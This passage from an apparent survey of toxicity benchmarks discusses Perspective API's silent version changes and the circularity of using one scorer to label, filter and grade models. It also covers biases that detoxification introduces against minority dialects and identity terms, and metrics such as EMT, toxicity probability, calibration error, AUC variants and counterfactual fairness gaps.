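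Rescoring shows that the measurements were unreliable, but not which version was more valid. The newer version may well have been better, since Jigsaw had reason to update the tool to recognise new slurs and correct old mistakes. But researchers could not return to the earlier version. Pozzobon and colleagues ask the owners of such tools to number their versions and announce changes. They advise researchers to publish their models' continuations with the date of scoring, and to rescore older continuations before comparing them with new ones. The organisers of a running benchmark could also keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, to check whether the scorer has changed.

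### One scorer as teacher, filter and examiner

A flawed measure does more damage when developers also use it to build the thing they measure. Hartmann and colleagues describe how this happened with Perspective:

1. Researchers scored texts with Perspective and used the scores as labels, either to train new toxicity detectors or to steer language models away from toxic text.
2. Developers scored large collections of web pages and deleted those above some threshold before training a language model on the rest.
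3. Researchers graded the finished detectors and models with Perspective, or with a benchmark that Perspective had labelled.

If Perspective wrongly flags a kind of harmless text at the first two steps, the model learns to avoid that text, and Perspective gives the model a better score for avoiding it at the last step.

Suppose a scorer catches every toxic sentence but also flags 30 per cent of harmless sentences that mention gay people. Three versions of a model generate 1,000 sentences each. The first is the original, the second was trained on text filtered with the scorer, and the third was trained on text from which people removed toxic material by hand. To isolate the effect of the scorer's error, assume the scorer's filter removes only harmless text.

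| Version | Toxic sentences | Harmless sentences about gay people | Sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 100 | 10 + 30 = 40 (4.0%) |
| Filtered with the scorer | 10 | 20 | 10 + 6 = 16 (1.6%) |
| Filtered by people | 5 | 100 | 5 + 30 = 35 (3.5%) |

The automatic filter cuts measured toxicity by 60 per cent but prevents no toxic sentences. Although the version filtered by people is half as toxic as the others, the benchmark ranks it far below the automatically filtered version, which has almost stopped mentioning gay people.

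A real filter also removes genuinely toxic text, so some of the improvement may remain when people do the grading. Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much of it remains. They base their account of the loop on their review and on earlier findings, the best of which come from Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind.

### What human graders found

Welbl and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on a collection of web pages. They then trained other versions on the same collection after filtering it with Perspective. The strictest filter removed every page that scored above 0.05 and left 22 per cent of the collection. They chose Perspective because it most closely matched what the benchmark would measure, so the filtered models were trained and evaluated against similar criteria.

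They also filtered the model's output by generating up to four continuations and keeping the first one that a classifier gave a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none was low enough. They trained a separate classifier for this to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and grading. But they trained it on Civil Comments, whose labels Jigsaw had organised, so the two classifiers probably shared some errors.

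The table gives the percentage of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Version | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate the toxicity of 300 continuations from each of several versions, with at least three people rating each continuation. The average ratings fell too, and their order mostly matched that of Perspective's scores. The improvement was therefore real, and Perspective's scores could distinguish a very toxic model from a much less toxic one.

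The scorer was much less useful for models that already produced little toxic text. People found far fewer toxic continuations among those scoring above 0.75 than their scores would lead one to expect. After the strongest filtering, most of the high scores were false alarms. Some of this is expected when detoxification works, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged text when there is little toxic text left to find.

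The mistakes followed a pattern, however. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter. A developer could therefore lower the score further partly by making the model avoid that word. Welbl and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether people would still judge text with better scores to be less toxic.

They found a similar problem when they prompted the models with tweets in African-American English and in English more typical of white Americans. Perspective's scores and the human graders' ratings showed different patterns.

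| Model and measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, at least one continuation in 25 toxic (Perspective) | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest training filter, at least one in 25 toxic (Perspective) | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered, average human rating from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter, average human rating from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the model's responses to the African-American dialect as more toxic both before and after filtering, but human raters found no clear difference. The human ratings cover only 100 continuations for each model and dialect, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could have missed a small difference.

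### What detoxification removed

To find out what else the filters had changed, Welbl and colleagues measured how well the models could predict various kinds of text. A model's loss on a text of n tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A high loss means the model predicts the text badly. Some researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

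The strictest training filter increased the loss on the least toxic web pages from 2.30 to 2.47, so perplexity rose by about 19 per cent. On the most toxic pages, the loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52, and perplexity grew to about two and a half times its earlier value. A toxicity filter should raise the loss on toxic text, but this one also raised it on harmless text.

But the loss increased unevenly. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased the loss more for the sentences about women. It also increased the loss more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for those about European Americans, with the largest increase for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The loss also increased more for tweets in African-American English than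 for tweets in white-aligned English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with GPT-2 medium, an even smaller model. They tested four detoxification methods, all of which relied on labels from Civil Comments. One, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal calculations as it generates text. PPLM made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

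Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for white-aligned English. Another method, GeDi, raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting. That figure has little bearing on practical use, because a model hardly works at that setting. For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues used a setting a hundred times weaker than GeDi's default, because the default had made perplexity nearly infinite.

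Xu and colleagues also asked crowd-workers to compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models' text was less toxic but usually lower in quality, and its quality was worse after prompts in African-American English. When the crowd-workers judged which continuation stayed on topic, they chose GeDi's half as often after those prompts as after prompts in the other dialect.

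Xu and colleagues blame the training data, in which minority dialect and the names of minority groups are correlated with toxic labels. A classifier trained on such data treats both as signs of toxicity, and every method that uses the classifier steers the language model away from them.

Several details limit these findings. Xu and colleagues trained the methods on news comments but tested them on tweets, which could account for some of the loss in quality. They also used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from their test data, which may have excluded the harmless tweets about minorities that toxicity classifiers handle worst. They predict that speakers of African-American English would have to change how they write to get good results from a detoxified model, and that the experience could harm them psychologically, but neither experiment included users.

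Loss can also understate the damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter lets through at least a share ε of any kind of text, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n

If a filter rejects 99 out of 100 texts about female actors, ε is 0.01, and the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6 / 100 = 0.046. That is a quarter of the increase that the strictest training filter caused on harmless web pages. Someone reading the loss figures could easily miss that the model had almost stopped producing text about female actors. Researchers who want to know whether a filter erases a group therefore need to count how often the group appears in the output.

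Both experiments date from 2021 and used models that are now long out of date. They show how a scorer's bias can enter a model, but measuring the size of the effect in a current model would require a new test. Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues as evidence that filtering removes minority language from training collections, but that experiment changed a model that was already trained. Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data itself, so their experiment is more direct evidence.

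### The case for Perspective

Researchers had good reasons to use Perspective. It was free, fast and available in 18 languages, so a small team could score millions of posts. Because many teams used it, they could compare their results, at least when they had used the same version. Silent retraining does little harm when researchers score everything in a single study in the same week.

Jigsaw was also unusually open about its mistakes. In 2018, its researchers reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores. The company then held a public competition to reduce the problem. Jigsaw's *Research* says that the competition used about 2 million comments from Civil Comments and that the team routinely publishes its data and code. This openness is part of the reason researchers could study Perspective's failures. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that its closed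 competitors have no comparable record, so the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than those competitors.

It was better than many alternatives on realistic data. The table compares its average precision on some of Tonneau and colleagues' random tweets with that of the best open hate-speech classifier and a small language model.

| Tweets | Perspective | Best open classifier | Llama 3.1 8B |
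|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% | 5.8% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| India | 42.9% | 7.8% | 13.4% |

Perspective did better than the open classifiers in all of the eight languages except German, although Jigsaw had designed it to find toxicity and the others were built to find hate speech. A classifier can therefore beat others that are better matched to the task if its developers had much more data. In English, however, Perspective led by only about one percentage point.

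### Open classifiers and moderation services

The easiest replacement is another classifier of the same kind. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports a correlation of 0.85 between the toxicity scores of Perspective and Detoxify for a set of tweets. Researchers can download Detoxify and keep using the same version, which prevents silent retraining. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so the high correlation may come partly from shared errors. According to its documentation, Detoxify also tends to score swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intention.

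Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained another open classifier, which did better than Perspective on the test comments from Civil Comments. Academics can evidently match Perspective at modest cost on the kind of data it was built for. Because the test labels also follow Jigsaw's definition, the result does not show whether the new classifier is better at measuring incivility or hate speech.

OpenAI's free moderation service sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Its correlation with Perspective in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* was lower, at 0.72, so the two sets of scores share only about half of their variation (0.72² = 0.52). Some of the disagreement may arise because the service gives no general toxicity score, and the paper used the highest category score instead. Without human labels for the same tweets, we can't say which tool was right.

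Hartmann and colleagues warn that using the OpenAI service would again make researchers dependent on a company's tool. Researchers access the service through a name that always refers to the latest model, so OpenAI can replace the model without their noticing, and the rescoring problem could happen again.

### Guard models and language-model judges

A researcher studying political incivility could write a policy describing threats to democratic institutions and give it to a guard model such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, instead of using a score for rudeness. This deals with the worst fault in using Perspective, which is that researchers have to measure the construct its owner chose.

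It also makes the policy part of the measure, so two teams that use the same guard model with different policies are measuring different things, even if both report a "toxicity rate". The model may also fail to apply the policy it is given. Röttger and colleagues found that people given a short definition of hate speech agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions. A guard model could likewise give much the same answers under two different policies, so researchers need to change the policy and check that the right labels change.

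General language models can also score toxicity. In *Critical Perspectives* (2022), Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins compared Perspective with a prompted GPT-3 on a benchmark of texts chosen to expose Perspective's weaknesses. More recently, Motte scored tweets by members of the US Congress with both Perspective and a language model instructed not to count respectful criticism as offensive. If both measures lead to the same conclusion about politicians, that conclusion is less likely to depend on the quirks of one scorer.

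*Elite Political Discourse has Become More Toxic in Western Countries* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) studied tweets by parliamentarians in 17 countries. Törnberg and Chueri had GPT-4.1 score incivility on a written scale from 0 to 3, and they published the prompt and named the exact model version. Others can therefore examine the definition, and they can repeat the scoring while OpenAI keeps that version available.

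Evidence is mixed on how well such judges agree with people. Tonneau and colleagues found that two small models from 2024 did worse than Perspective in every language tested. The 13 models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disagreed with people mostly about texts that people also disagreed about among themselves.

Language-model judges can also make the evaluation circular. If a developer uses the same model to select training text and grade the result, any harmless text that the judge wrongly marks as toxic will disappear from the output and the grade will improve. Using a judge from another company helps only if it makes different errors. Human labels on a sample of both high-scoring and low-scoring texts are a better check because they can reveal errors that both models share.

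### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a new scorer from what went wrong with Perspective. Five are technical and five concern how people should run it.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version behind every result | Jigsaw retrained it silently. |
| Validity | A statement of what the scores measure and where they stop applying | Researchers used toxicity scores for other constructs. |
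| Context | Information about speaker, target and conversation as input | It flagged reclaimed slurs and objections to hate. |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | Its scores did not track agreement among annotators. |
| Languages | Separate tests and results for each language | It was harsh on German and lenient on Hindi. |
| Independence | Open-source software outside the control of any one company, and no grading of models built from its own labels | One company could close it, and it graded its own pupils. |
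| Transparency | Public weights, training data and details of annotators | Nobody could trace the cause of its biases. |
| Legitimacy | A definition worked out with affected communities, including their disagreements | Jigsaw chose the definition. |
| Accountability | Regular outside audits with published corrections | Errors could persist unnoticed. |
| Sustainability | Money from several funders | It depended on one funder. |

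Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. They base this on the tools' documentation and did not test the tools. Their judgment seems harsh on open guard models, because a researcher could meet both requirements for a particular study by saving the model's weights, publishing the policy and checking the labels against human ones. However, no shared tool does this for everyone.

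Some of the requirements conflict. A fixed version of a scorer makes results repeatable, but it will miss slurs that people invent later. To update the scorer and keep earlier results repeatable, maintainers would have to run old versions alongside new ones, which costs more. Information about speakers can help a scorer recognise a reclaimed slur, but collecting it threatens the privacy of people who may already be targets of abuse. Using it also means giving up invariance, since the same words would get different scores depending on who wrote them.

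Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate the cost of such a tool, and they say they know of no lasting way to fund one. They point to organisations that already meet some of the requirements. EleutherAI numbers the versions of each test in its widely used evaluation software. MLCommons, a non-profit, took over the benchmarking platform Dynabench from Meta in 2022, so Dynabench did not have to close when Meta gave it up.

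As an immediate measure, the team scored 77 datasets with Perspective between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts, with the date of each query. Researchers can use them to compare a new scorer with Perspective on the same texts. But the archive has no scores for text produced later, and from January 2027 no one will be able to run RealToxicityPrompts on a new model with Perspective, the scorer it was designed for. To compare that model with older ones, researchers will have to find the older models' continuations, if they were published, and rescore them with the replacement.

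## Thresholds, averages and comparisons between groups

A toxicity benchmark can produce millions of separate scores. To report one number, researchers must decide how many texts to generate, which scores count as toxic, how to average the results and which groups to compare. Any of these choices can change which system looks safest, even if the scorer stays the same.

### The two metrics of RealToxicityPrompts

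Gehman and colleagues summarise a model's output in two ways. Let P be the set of prompts, k the number of continuations per prompt (normally 25) and t(cₚᵢ) the toxicity score of the ith continuation of prompt p. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these maxima:

EMT = (1/|P|) Σₚ max{t(cₚ₁), …, t(cₚₖ)}

Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that reaches the threshold of 0.5:

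TP = (number of prompts with max{t(cₚ₁), …, t(cₚₖ)} ≥ 0.5) / |P|

Two models can have almost the same expected maximum toxicity (EMT) but very different toxicity probabilities (TP). If a model's highest score is 0.95 for half of the prompts and 0.05 for the rest, its EMT is 0.50 and its TP is 50 per cent. If another model's highest score is 0.49 for every prompt, its EMT is 0.49 but its TP is zero, because no score reaches the 0.5 threshold.

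EMT is meant to capture the worst case, but Perspective's score estimates how likely people are to call a text toxic, not how much harm the text does. A crude insult can therefore score higher than a polite call to deport a minority.

TP is easy to mistake for the share of a model's output that is toxic. If each continuation independently has a 2 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, then

TP = 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

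If each continuation has a 1 per cent chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability (TP), which is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, is about 22 per cent. A model with a TP of 40 per cent may therefore write acceptable text 98 times out of 100.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) generated only one GPT-2 continuation per prompt. About 4.2 per cent of the continuations of non-toxic prompts crossed the threshold. Gehman and colleagues had reported a toxicity probability (TP) of 48 per cent for the same model and kind of prompt.

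If every continuation had the same 4.2 per cent risk, TP would be about 66 per cent, well above 48. The likely reason for the difference is that some prompts are much riskier than others. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's continuations are toxic overall:

| How the risk is spread | TP |
|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 2% risk per continuation | 40% |
| Half of the prompts have a 4% risk, the rest none | 32% |
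| 2% of the prompts always produce toxic text, the rest never | 2% |

Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every system they tested to write something scoring 0.9. This result is only roughly comparable with the 2026 figure, because Perspective had changed by then and Surana and colleagues used only some of the prompts.

Neither metric measures how often someone who asks a chatbot for one answer sees toxic text. The share of all continuations above the threshold is closer to that. TP is more useful if people can keep generating until they get something abusive. A low share is not always reassuring, because even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem in an application, as *GLaM* notes.

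### How many tries

*Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, points out that both metrics rise with the number of continuations. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity without a prompt was 0.44 over 25 generated texts and 0.65 over 100.

This affects one of the original comparisons. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One of them, PPLM, was so slow that they generated only ten continuations per prompt with it, on a tenth of the prompts. These are the results for non-toxic prompts:

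| System | Continuations per prompt | EMT | TP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | 0.51 | 48% |
| GPT-2 with a list of banned words | 25 | 0.48 | 43% |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 25 | 0.37 | 23% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 10 | 0.32 | 17% |

PPLM appears to have the best TP, but it had fewer chances to produce toxic text because its score is based on ten generations per prompt instead of 25. If all prompts were equally risky, a TP of 17 per cent over ten generations would become 1 − 0.83²·⁵, or about 37 per cent, over 25. If 17 per cent of prompts always produced toxic text and the others never did, it would stay at 17 per cent. The true figure lies somewhere between, so we can't tell from the table whether PPLM reduces toxicity more than further training does.

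Later researchers have kept the metrics but changed the settings. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, uses ten continuations of up to 512 tokens. *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a detoxification method, keeps 25 continuations and the 0.5 threshold but bases its main results on scores from Detoxify instead of Perspective. The two papers' figures are not comparable with each other or with the original ones.

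Taking the maximum also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless continuations at random, a model that never writes anything toxic will still have a TP of about 22 per cent.

### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of toxic texts. Among texts that score 0.7, about 70 per cent should be toxic:

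P(toxic | score = s) = s

Perspective's developers calibrated it with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from a classifier's raw scores to the share of toxic texts at each score. Gehman and colleagues give this as their reason for treating the score as a probability.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a scorer misses this ideal. Researchers sort N texts into bins by score and average the errors, weighting each bin b by its number of texts n_b:

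ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average score in b − share of toxic texts in b|

If texts in one bin score 0.9 on average but only 70 per cent of them are toxic, the scorer is overconfident in that bin, which contributes an error of 0.2. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found overconfidence in several guard models, including three versions of Llama Guard, but not in others such as MD-Judge.

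A well-calibrated scorer can still miss most harmful texts. Suppose 100 texts all score 0.4 and 40 of them are toxic. The calibration is perfect, yet a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the 40. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a similar combination in guard models. On data with no known overlap with their training sets, these models had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE) than general-purpose models, at 0.13 compared with 0.205. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent.

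The threshold also contains a value judgement. With calibrated scores, 0.5 gives the best results if missing a toxic text is exactly as bad as flagging a harmless one. More generally, the best threshold is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a toxic text is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A children's forum and an archive of war testimony would reasonably use different thresholds, but most users of RealToxicityPrompts keep 0.5.

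### Base rates

The share of toxic texts in a collection is its base rate. A detector's flags are much less reliable when the base rate is low, as it is in the random tweets in *HateDay*. If a detector catches 90 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, 95 per cent of its flags are correct when half of the texts are toxic, but only 15 per cent are correct when 1 per cent of the texts are toxic.

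Calibration also does not carry over between the two collections. In the first, where half the texts are toxic, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. In the second, which has 99 harmless texts for every toxic one, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 per cent.

Generation benchmarks have the same problem when models rarely produce toxic text. If a share r of a model's output is toxic, this detector will flag

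0.9r + 0.05(1 − r)

The detector flags 5.85 per cent of the output from a model whose true toxicity rate is 1 per cent, and 5.43 per cent from a model whose true rate is 0.5 per cent. The second model is half as toxic, but its benchmark score is barely better. To correct for this, researchers can have people label a sample of the output, use the labels to estimate the detector's two error rates, and then calculate the true toxicity rate. The sample has to come from the models under test, because a detector's error rates on news comments may not apply to chatbot answers.

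Base rates also differ between groups. In the Civil Comments data, Borkan and colleagues found that 28 per cent of comments mentioning homosexual people were toxic, compared with 14 per cent of those mentioning women. If the detector above had the same error rates for both groups, 88 per cent of its flags would be correct for the first group and 74 per cent for the second. When base rates differ, an imperfect detector cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across groups, so researchers have to choose which kind of equality they want.

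### Error rates on identity-term templates

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

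To measure the effect, they inserted about 50 identity terms into templates. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, while "I hate all [term]" is toxic. Half of the resulting 77,000 sentences were toxic. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless sentences that it flags. They compared the rate for each term, FPRₜ, with the rate for all sentences, FPR.

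False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A matching formula uses false negative rates, the shares of toxic sentences that a classifier misses. Both formulas need a threshold, and Dixon and colleagues used the score at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments.

They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen as harmless uses of the affected terms. The false positive equality difference fell from 74.13 to 52.94, whereas adding the same number of random passages gave 77.72. A sum over 50 terms cannot exceed 50, so these totals presumably combine the ten classifiers that the team trained with each method. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 to 11 percentage points. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, so a standard test would not have revealed the bias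 or the improvement.

A sum hides how the gaps are distributed. One term with a gap of 50 points gives the same total as 50 terms with gaps of one point each, although the first detector might make it impossible to discuss one group. Other researchers compare groups in pairs. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, use the false positive gap between a marginalised group g and another group h:

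FPR gap = |FPR_g − FPR_h|

Even when a gap in scores between groups is measured accurately, whom it harms, if anyone, depends on how the scores are used. Dixon and colleagues imagine a website whose classifier gives high toxicity scores to comments with the word "gay". If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people who use the word are treated unfairly. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those people's comments are published sooner than everyone else's. If the site publishes all reviewed comments together, the gap may affect no one.

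### Measures that compare rankings

A threshold can be avoided by checking only whether toxic comments score higher than harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues split the comments into those that mention a group and all others, called the background, and calculate three AUCs. Each has the form

AUC = P(a random toxic comment from one set scores higher than a random harmless comment from another)

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value means |
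|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The detector confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group. |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | Harmless comments about the group score too high. |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Toxic comments about the group score too low. |

For template sentences with the word "gay", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.57. It could tell toxic from harmless sentences that contained the word, but it often gave the harmless ones higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences about other groups. A later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.84. Real comments revealed more bias than the templates did, which suggests that good results on simple sentences are not enough to show that a model is unbiased.

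The three measures replaced pinned AUC, a single number from the Dixon paper. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set. Pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed. Pinned AUC mixes several comparisons whose weights depend on how many toxic and harmless sentences each group has.

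AUC and error rates can give opposite verdicts on the same detector. Suppose that it assigns these scores:

| | Every harmless comment | Every toxic comment |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so all three AUCs are 1. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the detector flags every harmless comment about the group and no other harmless comments. The FPR gap between the group and the background is therefore 100 percentage points at that threshold, but it is zero at a threshold of 0.7.

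A perfect set of AUCs therefore means that a suitable threshold exists, not that anyone uses it. Borkan and colleagues add another measure, the average equality gap, to detect such shifts. For harmless comments it is

AEG = 1/2 − P(a harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless comment about the group)

It is 0 if neither set tends to score higher, and it is 0.5 in the example above. AUCs suit a forum whose moderators read comments in order of score. For a benchmark with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the error rates at that threshold matter more.

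### Swapping the name of the group

The measures above compare different comments about different groups. A counterfactual test changes only the group named in a sentence. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, calculate the average change in a classifier's score f when they replace the identity term in a text x to produce new texts x′:

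Counterfactual gap(x) = average over x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

They tried two main ways of reducing the gap. One replaced all listed identity terms with a single marker. The other penalized the classifier during training whenever swapping terms changed its output. The last two columns show the counterfactual gap on harmless forum comments and the average difference between identity terms in the share of toxic comments caught.

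| Training | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Counterfactual gap | Gap in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.140 | 0.082 |
| Terms hidden | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.000 | 0.114 |
| Strong penalty | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.112 |

Hiding the terms produced a perfect counterfactual result, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would flag both harmless sentences. The penalty gave both sentences sensible scores. However, both methods made the classifier's protection against toxic comments less equal across groups, so the two fairness metrics moved in opposite directions.

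The improvement also depended on which terms were used in training. For terms left out of training, the strong penalty only reduced the counterfactual gap from 0.091 to 0.076. A benchmark that uses the training terms will therefore exaggerate how much fairer a detector has become.

A test that swaps personal names but uses only one name per group could easily mistake the effect of a particular name for bias against a group. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives toxicity scores for "I hate" followed by a celebrity's name: 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. The last three are all women, yet their scores differ by up to 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 would hide the differences by labelling all four sentences toxic, while a threshold of 0.75 would label only the Timberlake and Perry sentences toxic.

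### When equal scores are the wrong target

Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" turns a familiar insult into a harmless remark. Garg, Perot and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, because swapping the group also changes the sentence's effect. A detector that gives both sentences the same score either misses the insult or flags the harmless remark.

This explains part of the conflict in their results. The classifier with the strong penalty missed 83 comments that the ordinary one classified correctly, and one author judged that 27 of them were asymmetric. The team expected harmless comments to cause fewer such problems, so they tried applying the penalty only to those, but the classifier still learned to treat the terms alike in toxic comments.

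Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to identify which swaps of group names preserve a sentence's meaning. If a hateful post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Hispanics" can replace "Mexicans", but with "women" the post no longer makes sense as hate speech. They used GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each version, and required the hate speech detector to give both versions similar scores only when the new sentence was at least as probable as the original.

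This raised F1 for hate from 78.5 to 82.0 on posts from a white supremacist forum, but left it at 73.3 on posts from the social network Gab. The method for choosing swaps is less convincing. When annotators picked the better of two replacements, their choice matched GPT-2's only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probability also depends on how common a word is, which is the problem with "straight man" in stereotype benchmarks. The evaluation also counts smaller score differences as fairer on stereotypical sentences, although the paper argues that groups are not interchangeable in those sentences.

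Whether different scores are acceptable depends partly on how a platform uses them. Wang and colleagues point out that moderators often decide how urgently to escalate a post, not just whether to remove it. A forum could remove the same accusation against any group but send the version that repeats a dangerous stereotype to a human moderator first. It would then be appropriate for the posts to have the same label but different priority scores.

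A benchmark can label each version of a sentence separately, because changing the group it names can change whether it is toxic. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" are both harmless, so a difference in their scores is an error. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" have different labels, so the detector should score them differently. The detector then needs to give equal scores only to pairs that people have judged equivalent.

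### Equal weights, rankings and uncertainty

Stereotype benchmarks give trivial and vicious items equal weight, and toxicity metrics have much the same problem. In TP, a mild insult that scores 0.51 counts as much as a death threat. Dixon's sum gives "Canadian" the same weight as "gay", although a false alarm may matter more for a group that people often try to silence. Reporting results separately by group and type of harm avoids some of this problem but doesn't produce a single overall score.

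Like StereoSet's stereotype score, AUC records only which of two texts scores higher. The ranking means more for AUC because there is a correct order: people have labelled one text toxic and the other harmless. In many stereotype pairs, neither sentence is clearly the one a good model should prefer. Toxicity metrics also avoid the 50 per cent target, under which opposite biases can cancel out. Dixon's formula adds up the absolute values of the gaps, so a detector that is 30 points too harsh on one group and 30 points too lenient on another gets a total of 60 instead of zero.

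Toxicity researchers have also often handled uncertainty better. Dixon and colleagues trained each classifier ten times to show how much the results varied. Gehman and colleagues used a bootstrap for unprompted text. They generated 10,000 texts per model, drew random samples from them 1,000 times and measured the spread of the results. *Safety-Flag* gives 95 per cent intervals for its calibration errors.

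Large test sets can give a false sense of precision. The 77,000 sentences in the Dixon test are variations on far fewer templates, so a mistake on one template may recur for dozens of terms. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with 66 legal scenarios, each reworded about 15 times. They used a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole scenarios instead of individual questions and usually gives wider, more realistic intervals. Template tests of toxicity detectors need the same method, with each template as a cluster.

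## Testing whether a benchmark's results support its claims

Companies use toxicity scores to argue that a model is safe enough for customer service or moderation. The score comes from one set of prompts, one task and one scorer, but the claim usually covers much more of the model's behavior. Researchers can test such a claim by changing the prompts, task or scorer and checking whether the result holds.

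### Four benchmarks under changed conditions

In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) tested whether four benchmarks' results support their claims, using five chat models that were all old by 2026.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What its classifier detects |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1,000 sentence openings | Toxicity (Perspective API, threshold 0.5) |
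| ToxiGen | 6,541 hateful or neutral statements about minorities | Toxicity (ToxDectRoBERTa) |
| HarmBench | 200 harmful requests | Compliance with the request (a Llama 2 classifier) |
| DoNotAnswer | 939 requests that a model should refuse | Refusal (Longformer) |

In the first experiment, the models had to summarise each prompt instead of responding to it. The table gives results for the original task, then for summarisation.

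| Model | Toxic output, RealToxicityPrompts (toxic prompts) | Toxic output, ToxiGen (hateful prompts) | Compliance, HarmBench | Refusals, DoNotAnswer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
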